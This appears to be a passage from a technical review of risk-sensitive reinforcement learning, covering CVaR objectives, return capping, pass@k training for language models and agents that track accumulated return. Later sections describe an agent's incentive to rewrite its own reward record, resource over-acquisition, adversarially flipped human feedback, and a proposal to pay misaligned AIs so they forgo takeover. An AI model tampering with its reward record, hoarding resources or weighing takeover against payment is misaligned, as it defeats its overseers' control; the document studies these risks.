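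The sampler requires some control over the training environment, which is easy to get in a simulator but harder elsewhere. Even outside a simulator, Greenberg and colleagues suggest that a company could, for example, collect driving data at riskier times of day.

### Capping returns instead of discarding them

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode and needs no such control. It replaces each episode's return G with min(G, c), for some cap c. The agent still learns from episodes that do well, but gets no extra credit for returns above the cap. The paper proves that if c is the VaR of the best CVaR policy, then any policy that maximises the average capped return also maximises CVaR.

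The result follows quickly from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, because

min(G, η) = η − (η − G)+

Maximising the average return capped at c is the same as minimising the expected shortfall below c, so return capping solves the inner problem at η = c. Mead and colleagues spread the capped return over the episode using the telescoping reward min(C′, c) − min(C, c), where C and C′ are the accumulated returns before and after the latest environment reward.

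The right cap is unknown, so the algorithm moves it slightly towards the current policy's VaR after each batch. Training can get stuck, as it can with ROSA, the alternating method of Bisi and colleagues. If the cap falls to the return of a do-nothing policy, every acceptable policy has the same capped return and learning stops. Mead and colleagues prevent this with a minimum cap, usually set slightly above the do-nothing return.

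They made the guarded maze harder by charging for every step, with no limit of 32, and ran each method six times:

| Method | Safe long path | Risky short path | Failed to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst episodes only, with a modern algorithm (PPO) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Worst episodes only, original method | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In a betting game adapted from Bäuerle and Ott's casino example, the original method learned never to bet, which gives a CVaR of about zero, and return capping did better. In a smaller version of the maze, PPO on the worst episodes found the long path every time, but return capping needed about half as many steps. On a driving task the two methods performed nearly equally well, except that two of the eight PPO runs failed and none of the return-capping runs did. Mead and colleagues did not compare return capping with Greenberg and colleagues'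 remedy, so it isn't clear which is better when a designer can control the environment.

The minimum cap is the weak point, because a value of η that is right for the final policy can evidently be a poor one to learn with. In theory, the cap should equal the VaR of the best policy, but a minimum cap at that level gave the best results in the betting game and the worst in both mazes. With a cap of about −4, the agent quickly settled on the short path and stopped exploring. With a minimum cap of −151 in the larger maze, path length at first made no difference to the agent, so it had time to discover the safe path. In a lunar-landing task, a cap based on a cautious baseline did not work consistently, so Mead and colleagues had to use the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, which took another 400,000 steps to learn.

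*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* describes a different way to use the discarded episodes. CVaR is by definition an average of VaRs, so mixing CVaR with this average in any proportion leaves the objective's value unchanged, but the gradients differ. The quantile part can learn from every episode, through a recursion like the one in quantile Q-learning. In tasks where one can check whether the agent avoids the risk, the combined method needed much less data than the standard CVaR gradient. The paper also reviews a method by Kim and Min (2024), which multiplies each reward by the predicted probability that the episode will end in the tail, given the state and the accumulated return.

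### What a Markov policy gives up

Most of these methods train a policy on the original state, without the accumulated return. In the two-payment example, this limits CVaR at level 1/2 to 2 instead of 3, however well the method uses the data.

Wang and colleagues built a small environment in which every Markov policy provably falls short of the best value, and their algorithms, which learn on the augmented state, found the optimum. They also proved that a policy gradient on the augmented state converges to the best policy when rewards are discrete. Earlier results for risk-averse policy gradients showed only convergence to a local optimum, and only in the limit of infinite training.

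Other methods learn the whole distribution of future returns at each state and pick the action whose distribution has the best CVaR. This rule ignores what the agent has already earned. In the two-payment example, an agent that follows it at level 1/2 always chooses Safe. Moghimi and Ku credit Lim and Malik (2022) with showing that the rule in general optimises neither static nor nested risk. Lim and Malik proposed a correction that tracks past rewards, but it assumes that some Markov policy on the original state is optimal for CVaR. That assumption fails in Wang and colleagues' environment.

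The usual argument for Markov policies is practical. According to *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, a policy that tracks a risk level depends on both a learned value function and a learned choice of action, and the two together can be hard to learn reliably with neural networks. A Markov policy may therefore be reasonable in some tasks, but its limitations don't show up in the common benchmarks. In the guarded maze, the long path is the safe choice whatever the agent has collected so far. In the betting game, the state is the number of tokens the agent holds, so it already contains the accumulated return. Doing well on both doesn't show that a method can handle a task like the two-payment example.

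It isn't always clear whether a paper trained its policy on the augmented state or only on the original state. Mead and colleagues define their policy on the augmented state, but the states they list for the mazes and the driving task contain only the agent's position. The quantile-gradient paper also classifies their method, return capping, as Markov.

### Language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. Each state can be reached by only one route, so the states form a tree, which is the exception in Skalse and Abate's theorem.

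Developers who train such a model with reinforcement learning often give it a single reward R at the end, such as a score from a second model or the result of a program that checks the answer. The accumulated return is then zero until the last token, so recording it gives the model no extra information. To maximise E[f(R)], the developer uses f(R) as the final reward. For CVaR, the final reward is min(R, η), as in return capping. A model that works as an agent over many steps and collects rewards that don't appear in its text, such as the results of hidden tests, would still need a record of its accumulated return.

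The threshold η still needs choosing, and with pass-or-fail rewards no threshold helps much. When R can only be 0 or 1, every increasing f gives the same ranking of policies, because E[f(R)] depends only on the success rate p. A curved utility just rescales the reward. CVaR becomes

max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α)

which at α = 0.05 is zero for every success rate up to 95%. A model that solves a problem 60% of the time gets no credit for improving to 90%. This is blindness to success in its purest form.

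A developer also has to decide what the tail is a tail of. Consider two models that each give a harmful answer 5% of the time. Model A does so at random, on any prompt. Model B always gives a harmful answer to 5% of prompts and never to the others. With a reward of 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one, CVaR at level 0.05 depends on the grouping:

| Tail taken over | Model A | Model B |
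|---|---|---|
| All answers to all prompts together | 0 | 0 |
| Answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts | 0 | 0.95 |
| Prompts, each scored by its average reward | 0.95 | 0 |

The bottom row suits a developer who worries about people searching for prompts that break the model. The middle row is better if someone might ask the same question many times and use the worst reply. The two models look the same when everything is pooled.

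The choice also affects how noisy training is. A typical batch might hold 16 answers to each of 64 prompts. At α = 0.05, the tail for a single prompt is less than one answer, so there is nothing to average. The pooled tail has about 51 answers, but if the model always fails on three of the prompts, those failures fill 48 of the 51 places. The gradient then carries almost no information about the other 61 prompts.

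Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied the idea to toxic text with older models such as GPT-2. They trained on the lowest-scoring answers in each batch and introduced the restriction gradually, as in soft risk. On difficult prompts, the resulting models produced less toxic text than models fine-tuned in the ordinary way. This early result used small models and graded rewards, which avoid the pass-or-fail problem.

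*RiskPO* (2025) uses a risk objective for a different purpose, to make models better at reasoning. Ordinary training on the average reward tends to make a model repeat the solutions it already finds easily. *RiskPO* instead puts extra weight on the lower part of the reward distribution. It also groups questions into bundles and scores each bundle as a whole, which avoids the pass-or-fail problem. A bundle of five questions has six possible scores instead of two. If the model solves each question half the time, it fails all five in only 3% of bundles, so the worst 20% contains a mixture of scores and the gradient doesn't vanish. On mathematics and coding problems, *RiskPO* outperformed GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares each answer with the average for its prompt.

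### Corrupted human comparisons

Many rewards for language models come from people who compare two answers and pick the better one. Some of those judgments are careless, and some could be malicious. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) ask how much damage such judgments do when the goal is CVaR. They study an ordinary decision process whose reward is linear in known features, but the mechanism should matter for language models too.

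In each of K episodes, a person compares the agent's run with one fixed reference run. The person is more likely to prefer the agent's run when its total reward is higher relative to the reference run's. An adversary sees each answer and may flip it, up to C times across the K episodes. The agent never sees a numerical reward. It estimates rewards from the comparisons and subtracts them from its budget, which is the reward it still needs, so errors in the estimates also make the budget wrong.

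When the agent knows the transition probabilities, its total loss of CVaR over the K episodes is at most of the order of

(d/κ) · [ √(K/α) + C/α ]

up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here d is the number of reward features, and κ measures how sharply people's choices respond to a difference in reward. The √(K/α) term is the cost of learning from honest but random answers, and C/α is the cost of the flips. A small α multiplies the first term by √(1/α), much as it does when the agent sees numerical rewards, but it multiplies the second by 1/α, which is 20 at α = 0.05. The difference arises because CVaR can give a single bad run up to 1/α times its normal weight, and an adversary can aim the errors at exactly those runs. Honest mistakes are spread around.

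Ignoring constant factors, the two terms are equal at about 224 flips in a million episodes when α = 0.05. For the mean, they would be equal at 1,000 flips. Both terms are upper limits, so the real damage may be smaller.

Ni and Lai protect the agent by giving less weight to comparisons involving features about which it has little information, since a single false answer there can shift the estimate substantially. The algorithm sets each weight before it receives the answer, so the adversary cannot influence the weight. In simulations with four kinds of attack, this reduced the total loss compared with an otherwise similar method that weighted all comparisons equally.

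### Success in at least one of k tries

Developers often let a model attempt a hard problem several times and keep any answer that passes a check. The relevant measure is then pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent tries succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a small increase in p raises it by

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

times that increase. The reason is that a try makes a difference only if all the others fail, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1), and any of the k tries could be the one that does so.

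Training on pass@k therefore multiplies the usual gradient for each prompt by this factor. For k = 8:

| Success rate p | Weight on the prompt |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 |
| 0.26 | about 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000008 |

Training on pass@k gives little weight to prompts the model usually solves and concentrates on the ones it usually fails. Pass@k rises with the success rate on any single prompt, so the objective only changes how the model trades one prompt against another. Although it requires only one success in k attempts at a prompt, it favours even performance across prompts. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another solves one of them 90% of the time and the other 10%. Both have an average success rate of 0.5, but their average pass@8 scores are 0.996 and 0.785.

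A high weight doesn't help if the model never succeeds during training. If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.01, eight tries include a success only about 8% of the time, and without one there is nothing to reinforce. When p is higher, noise is a problem. If the batch contains exactly k tries, a simple unbiased method gives credit to a successful try only when all the others failed. With k = 8 and p = 0.5, that happens in about 3% of batches. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) reduces the noise by drawing more than k tries and averaging over all the groups of k among them. It also lowers k as training goes on, so that the model improves on single tries as well.

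A developer who needs reliability would instead want all k tries to succeed. This has probability p^k and weight kp^(k−1), which reverses the pattern in the table. A prompt with a success rate of 0.9 gets a weight of 3.8, and one with a success rate of 0.1 gets almost none. Training on this goal from the start would stall on every hard prompt, much as CVaR training stalls in the maze. Raising k gradually from 1 would avoid that, for the same reason that soft risk starts with α at 1.

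## How does an agent that watches its accumulated return behave?

An agent that records its accumulated return can change its attitude to risk during an episode. If it has a target and falls behind, it may gamble. Once it passes the target, or can no longer reach it, it may have no reason to prefer one action to another. These behaviours come from the objectives, so better training would not remove them. The agent's actions also depend on the recorded return, so it matters who can change that record and when it resets to zero.

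### Gambling when behind

How a bad start affects an agent depends on its objective. In the two-payment example, an agent maximising CVaR at level 1/2 chooses Risky after a payment of 0 and Safe after a payment of 4. The square-root agent does the reverse, and an agent with exponential utility makes the same choice after either payment.

Threshold goals produce the most extreme gambling. Suppose a gambler has 50 units, needs 100, and wins each even-money bet with probability 18/38, as on red at an American roulette table. Staking all 50 at once succeeds with probability 0.47, while betting one unit at a time until the money reaches 0 or 100 succeeds with probability of about 0.005. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in 1965 that no strategy beats "bold play", in which the gambler stakes everything or just enough to reach the target, whichever is less.

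The casino keeps an average of 1/19 of every unit staked. The gambler ends with either 100 or nothing, so the probability of success is the average final amount divided by 100:

P(success) = (50 − average total staked / 19) / 100

The single bet stakes 50. Unit bets stake about 940 on average before the game ends, so the gambler loses nearly everything to the casino on average. A gambler who already has 75 should stake only 25, and then succeeds with probability 0.72. If the probability of winning each bet were 20/38 instead, the single bet would succeed 53% of the time and unit bets 99.5%. An agent that has fallen behind should therefore bet boldly when the bets are unfavourable or time is short, but not in every situation.

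An agent maximising CVaR would refuse all the bets at 18/38. As in return capping, it maximises the average of min(G, η), and a bet that loses money on average cannot raise that average. When this agent is far behind, it stops avoiding risk, but it won't accept a lower average to take more risk. In the two-payment example, it chooses Risky after a payment of 0 because Risky pays 3 on average and Safe pays 2. If Risky paid 6 only 30% of the time, its average would be 1.8, and a CVaR agent that was 6 short of η would choose Safe. An agent that must reach 6 would still choose Risky, because it can't reach 6 with Safe.

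Threshold and quantile agents ignore the size of a failure, so they take the same gamble however much they could lose. If Risky gave a reward of −1,000 when it failed, instead of 0, an agent that must reach a return of 6 would still choose it after an earlier reward of 0, and its average return would be −245.5. A CVaR agent would switch to Safe.

Good luck can make a CVaR agent more cautious. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, simulated an agent crossing a grid beside a lava pit. The agent took a fairly risky route at first, then stayed further from the pit near the end. They call this an inverted "house money" effect, because gamblers are known to bet more freely with their winnings.

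### When nothing is left to gain

A threshold agent gives every action the same value when it is sure to reach its target or sure to miss it. For instance, if the target in the two-payment example is 10 and the coin pays 0, neither action can reach it. A CVaR agent is indifferent only when it is sure to reach its target, because when it is sure to fall short it maximises the average return.

When actions are tied, the agent must still pick one, and its choice may depend on the order in which its code lists them, a random number or small errors in its learned values. This is a safety problem if one of the tied actions does damage that the objective doesn't count.

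### Experiments with a chosen return

Ávila Pires and colleagues tested these ideas with a neural-network agent called DηN (pronounced "din"). It receives its stock as an input, estimates the distribution of future rewards for each action, and picks the action with the highest average utility, breaking ties at random. Most tests used 4-by-4 grids and a discount of 0.997, with 30 separately trained agents and 200 test episodes for each setting.

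In the simplest test, the agent had to achieve a target return, with f(x) = −|x|. One corner of the grid gave a reward of 2 and another gave −1. For eight targets between −8 and 7, the average return was within 0.15 of the target. When the target was negative, the agent sought out the penalties. In a second grid, with a discount of 1/2 and only a positive reward, it hit targets from 1 down to about 0.06 by waiting before it collected the reward.

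For CVaR, the grid had a safe exit with a reward of 1 and another exit with a reward of 3, surrounded by cells that gave a reward of −2 half the time. The same trained agent chose the safe exit at low α and the dangerous one more often as α rose. Some episodes ended with a return of zero, which is a bad result at any α. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute this to the choice of starting stock, which the agent searches for using imperfect estimates. An error can make the expected shortfall look like zero for every action. The agent then moves at random while its negative stock grows, until it can no longer make up the difference.

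Another test used the average over the best fraction of outcomes as the objective, which rewards risk-seeking. The agent could only move down or right. Each step down the left edge gave a reward of 1.5 or 0 with equal probability, while moving right led to certain rewards of 1. An agent that always went down would get the maximum of about 4.5 with probability 1/8 and nothing with the same probability. At the most risk-seeking settings, DηN got the maximum about 1/8 of the time but got nothing only about 3% of the time.

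Random tie-breaking explains the difference. If the first step down pays 0, the agent can no longer beat its starting target, so all actions have a utility of zero and it moves at random. A return of zero then requires three unlucky payments and two random choices to go down:

(1/2)⁵ = 0.03125

After the setback, the agent was indifferent between its actions, although an observer might think it had become prudent. A program that broke ties by always choosing "down" would have ended with nothing four times as often.

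The hardest test was the video game Pong, in which each point won or lost changes the score by 1. The agent saw the screen and a starting stock that encoded the desired discounted score:

| Desired score | Average score achieved |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −0.23 |
| −1 | −1.03 |
| −2 | −2.06 |
| −4 | −3.97 |

These averages come from 12 training runs. The agent could win or lose by a chosen margin, but it fell well short of 4. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few useful examples of high scores.

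To get these results, the experiments limited episodes to 25 seconds, because discounting would reduce the value of a point scored after a minute to 0.07. The training program also rewrote the stocks in stored experience, so that the agent could learn what each move would have meant with other starting stocks. Without this "stock editing", the Pong results could not be reproduced. The experiments are good evidence that one network can pursue many targets, but weaker evidence about risk in complex settings, since the tests of CVaR and risk-seeking used only small grids.

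### Breaking ties by expected return

When the agent is indifferent between actions, it can choose the one with the highest average return. In the two-payment example at α = 1/4, always choosing Safe has a CVaR of 2. Choosing Safe after 0 and Risky after 4 has the same CVaR, because Risky then leaves the agent with at least 4. The tie-break selects this second policy, which raises the mean from 4 to 4.5 without lowering CVaR.

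*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) turns this into an algorithm that first computes a policy for CVaR and estimates that policy's VaR from simulated runs. If a run goes well enough that it no longer affects the CVaR, the agent picks the action with the best average result from those that still guarantee a final result no worse than that VaR.

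The tie-break was compared with planning for CVaR alone in four simulated problems. In stock control at level 0.02, it raised average profit from about 114 to 150, while the average over the worst 2% of runs stayed at about 13. An agent that maximised only the mean earned 164 on average but lost 16 in the worst 2%. In a betting game at level 0.2, the tie-break raised average final wealth from 17 to 24 with almost no change in CVaR. At level 0.02, the agent never bet, so the tie-break made no difference.

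Rigter and colleagues' algorithm builds on the risk-level method of Chow, Tamar and colleagues, which can overstate CVaR, so the algorithm may not always preserve the true optimum. The tie-break doesn't depend on that method, because an agent that tracks a budget can also compare expected shortfalls first and average returns second. With a neural network, exact ties are rare, so the designer has to decide how close two shortfalls must be to count as equal. A wide tolerance gives up some CVaR for a better average return.

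Rigter and colleagues also found that the older method is needlessly cautious after good luck. It sets the risk level to zero in such runs and guards against the worst case, even where CVaR doesn't require it. Gagne and Dayan's planner also lowers the risk level after good luck, so some of its caution near their lava pit may be unnecessary. But in the two-payment example at α = 1/2, choosing Safe after a payment of 4 is necessary.

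### Changing the plan midway

Moghimi and colleagues call a policy time-consistent if it is optimal at the start and remains optimal at every later decision. A policy that is optimal for CVaR can fail to meet this definition if the agent recalculates CVaR along the way. Suppose the coin in the two-payment example has paid 0, and the agent now maximises the CVaR of the remaining payment, again at level 1/2. Safe has a CVaR of 2 and Risky has 0, so the agent chooses Safe, although it originally planned to choose Risky in this case. It also chooses Safe after a payment of 4. Measured from the start, the agent that recalculates gets a CVaR of 2, while the agent that keeps to its plan gets 3.

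Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example in which bad luck is rarer. An agent with α = 0.1 receives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise reaches a state B, where it can take a sure 0 or gamble on 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Seen from the start, B is the entire worst tenth of outcomes, so the agent should maximise its average there by taking the gamble, which averages 0.7. But an agent that applies α = 0.1 afresh in B considers only the worst tenth of outcomes there, the −2, and takes the sure 0.

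The committed agent can keep its plan by raising its risk level from 0.1 to 1 when it reaches B. Carrying a budget has the same effect, because the agent keeps minimising the same expected shortfall and never repeats the search for η. The inconsistency appears when someone restarts that search mid-episode.

Whether a plan is consistent also depends on how later decisions are judged. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a proof that a policy optimal for static CVaR is time-consistent under a CVaR whose level varies over time, though the right levels are hard to derive. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) takes a policy that no other policy uniformly beats and constructs step-by-step risk measures under which it is consistent. Consistency alone is therefore weak evidence that an objective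 is sensible.

Discounting can cause reversals too. With some forms of hyperbolic discounting, an agent prefers $1 today to $1.10 tomorrow, but prefers $1.10 in 366 days to $1 in 365 days. The time-dependent policies of Moghimi and colleagues avoid these reversals because every decision uses the weights set at the start. In experiments, including on Atari games, these policies performed better than an earlier method that did not correct for them.

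### Nested risk and its price

A nested risk measure avoids recalculation problems by applying the measure at every step. For CVaR, the value of a policy is

CVaR[ R₁ + γ CVaR[ R₂ + γ CVaR[ R₃ + … ] ] ]

with the same α throughout. A planner can work backwards on the original state, because each step needs only the value of the next one. The agent ignores its accumulated return, so it doesn't gamble to catch up. In the two-payment example at α = 1/2, it chooses Safe every time.

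The drawback of nested CVaR is that its caution compounds over time. Gagne and Dayan describe a chain in which each step pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of a single step is −1. Over four steps, nested CVaR is −4, the return when all four steps go wrong, which happens on average once in 10,000 runs. Static CVaR over the same four steps is about 0.88, because even the worst tenth of runs mostly contain several good steps. Lengthening the chain lowers the nested value and raises the static value, although each added step is favourable on average.

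In another of their examples, the agent earns a reward only if it survives a series of steps, each with a 5% chance of ending the run. Nested CVaR at α = 0.1 treats this chance as 50%. Over ten steps, the real probability of survival is about 60%, but the nested agent plans as if it were 0.1%. Gagne and Dayan also give a problem where a nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a tiny chance of losing 5. In the lava pit example, the nested agent went straight to the far edge of the grid before crossing.

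Muni and colleagues also describe nested policies as often too conservative and harder to interpret. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) agrees that interpretability is the main attraction of static measures. A regulator can check the average over the worst 10% of runs, but a nested value has no equally simple meaning. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) still uses nested risk to train language models because it fits the Bellman equation, and accepts the extra conservatism.

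Even nested CVaR doesn't guarantee that every optimal plan is consistent. In the two-payment example, the worst half of the possibilities is a first payment of 0, after which the nested value is 2 with Safe. The choice after a payment of 4 doesn't change the value calculated at the start, so a plan to choose Risky there is also optimal. But once the payment of 4 arrives, Risky is worth 0 and Safe is worth 2. Moghimi and Ku explain that CVaR allows such ties because it ignores improvements outside the tail. Giving the mean some weight in the measure removes the ties.

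### Errors and tampering

Erasing the record of past rewards would change how a budget-tracking agent behaves, but not how an agent maximising expected return behaves. Suppose the goal in the two-payment example is to reach 6, and a fault resets the recorded return to 0 after the first payment. The budget-tracking agent then always chooses Risky and succeeds half the time instead of three quarters. If the record is stuck at 4, the agent always chooses Safe and again succeeds half the time. An error that understates the return can make the agent gamble, and one that overstates it can make the agent indifferent between its options.

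These results follow from calculation, but in the Pong experiment the same network, given the same screen, played to win or to lose depending on its starting stock. Anyone who could change that input could change the agent's goal without changing its weights.

The agent may have an incentive to change the record, because the telescoping reward depends on it. If the agent can write to the record, it can earn the reward for reaching 6 without collecting 6. In the two-payment example, doing so after a payment of 0 would raise its chance of the reward from 1/2 to 1. After a payment of 4, it would gain nothing, because Safe already guarantees the reward. The incentive is therefore strongest when the agent is behind, which is also when it is most willing to gamble.

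Ordinary agents can also gain from faking rewards, possibly without limit, whereas an agent with a threshold goal gains nothing more by entering a total above the target. A sensible precaution is to keep the official record outside the agent's control and compute rewards from it. This doesn't help if the agent can corrupt the measurements used to update the record, and the agent still needs a correct total as an input when it acts.

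### Where an episode begins

The designer also has to choose when the record of accumulated return starts, and this choice can change how the agent behaves. Suppose an agent makes 100 independent choices between a sure 2 and an even chance of 6 or 0, and maximises CVaR at level 1/2. If each choice is a separate episode, the agent always takes the sure 2, because the gamble has a CVaR of 0. If all 100 choices form one episode, always taking the sure 2 gives 200, while always gambling averages 300 overall and about 276 in the worst half of runs, so the agent should gamble at least some of the time.

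Short episodes can also encourage repeated gambling. An agent with a daily target may take a large risk every evening that it is behind, whereas an agent with a yearly target could make up the loss later. But in a year-long episode, a large early loss can affect the agent's behaviour for the rest of the year.

Exponential utility avoids this problem when the choices are independent and there is no discounting. With a risk-aversion parameter of 0.3, the agent takes the sure 2 whether it faces one choice or a hundred. It also ignores its past gains, so resetting the record doesn't change its choices.

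### Bounded goals and spare resources

An agent with a fixed target may keep acquiring things after it has enough, because it can nearly always raise its probability of success a little. Suppose a task needs one working part and each part fails 10% of the time. One part gives a 90% chance of success, two give 99% and three give 99.9%. With no penalty for extra parts, an agent maximising the probability of success always adds another. If each part lowers its score by 0.001, it stops at three, since the fourth would add only 0.0009. Such a penalty limits the agent's use of only those resources that the designer thought to include.

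A quantile goal has a similar problem. Once the agent reaches its current target often enough, reaching it more reliably has no value, but the agent can use the same resources to aim for a higher target. A designer could instead accept any policy that succeeds at least 90% of the time. That removes the reward for acquiring more, but the agent is then indifferent between a modest policy and one that seizes everything available.

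Another grid experiment by Ávila Pires and colleagues contains a small example of over-collection. The agent had to finish quickly with a total at or above a stated minimum, and one cell paid 1 for every step spent there. They ran the test with two penalties for each unit of shortfall:

| Required minimum | Average collected, penalty 50 | Average collected, penalty 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.73 |
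| 1 | 1.41 | 3.38 |
| 2 | 2.47 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 3.62 | 5.83 |

With a minimum of 0 and the larger penalty, the agent took 12 steps on average to finish a task that needed 5. An optimal agent would behave almost the same under both penalties. This agent probably collected a margin it didn't need because its estimates contained small errors, which the larger penalty magnified. The experiment shows how a harsh penalty for missing a bounded goal can lead an imperfect agent to take more than the goal requires, but it doesn't show an agent seeking power.

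### Making AI systems risk-averse for safety

Some researchers propose risk aversion as a protection against AIs whose goals differ from their developers'. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to be risk-averse in money, computing power and other resources. Developers could then pay a misaligned AI to cooperate, because it would prefer a likely small payment to a small chance of taking over.

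The recommended utility is exponential, written as

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Suppose a rebellion would succeed with probability 0.5 and bring unlimited wealth, and the AI thinks that its developers would pay a promised sum x with probability 0.51. Failure in either case leaves it with nothing. It cooperates if

0.51 (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which requires a payment of about $394. An AI that maximised expected resources would demand more than half the universe, even if it were certain of being paid.

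Exponential utility suits this purpose partly because the AI's current wealth doesn't affect its choices. It wouldn't become bolder as it grew richer or gamble to recover a loss, and trainers could judge its choices without knowing what it had received before. Forethought adds that such an AI has no reason to abandon its caution when a gamble is repeated many times.

Too much risk aversion would cause a different harm. Suppose the AI could either steal $10 with probability 0.99 or cooperate for $394 with probability 0.51. Under the utility above, it would cooperate. If the coefficient were 0.1 instead of 0.01, it would steal, because it would value the near-certain $10 more than the less certain $394.

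Forethought accepts that AIs under the proposal would still want more resources, and argues that this drive may be so hard to prevent that it is better to shape it. The proposal fails if the AI is more confident of a successful takeover than of being paid, so it might only delay an attempt until the odds improve. Forethought replies that weaker AIs, which are less sure of winning, could help solve the problem before stronger ones arrive. A risk-averse AI might also seize control to make its future more predictable, but Forethought argues that a slightly higher payment would outweigh this motive. Nobody can safely test these arguments by giving an AI a real opportunity to take over.

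In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can produce the preference itself. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four language models to behave as if the description were always present. The training prompts were open-ended situations, while the main tests offered a menu of gambles with stated probabilities. The models became much more risk-averse and were competitive with models trained directly on such menus.

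The results were less consistent when the tests changed format, for example by hiding the decision inside a larger task. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the other training methods. On the two Gemma models, the other methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every item that tested whether it would accept a gamble close to the break-even point.

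All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which the training didn't aim for. The tests measured choices in hypothetical situations, so they are weak evidence of what an agent would do with real resources over a long task. Dhoot and colleagues recommend auditing the character descriptions before anyone relies on them for safety, because small changes in wording altered the models' behaviour.
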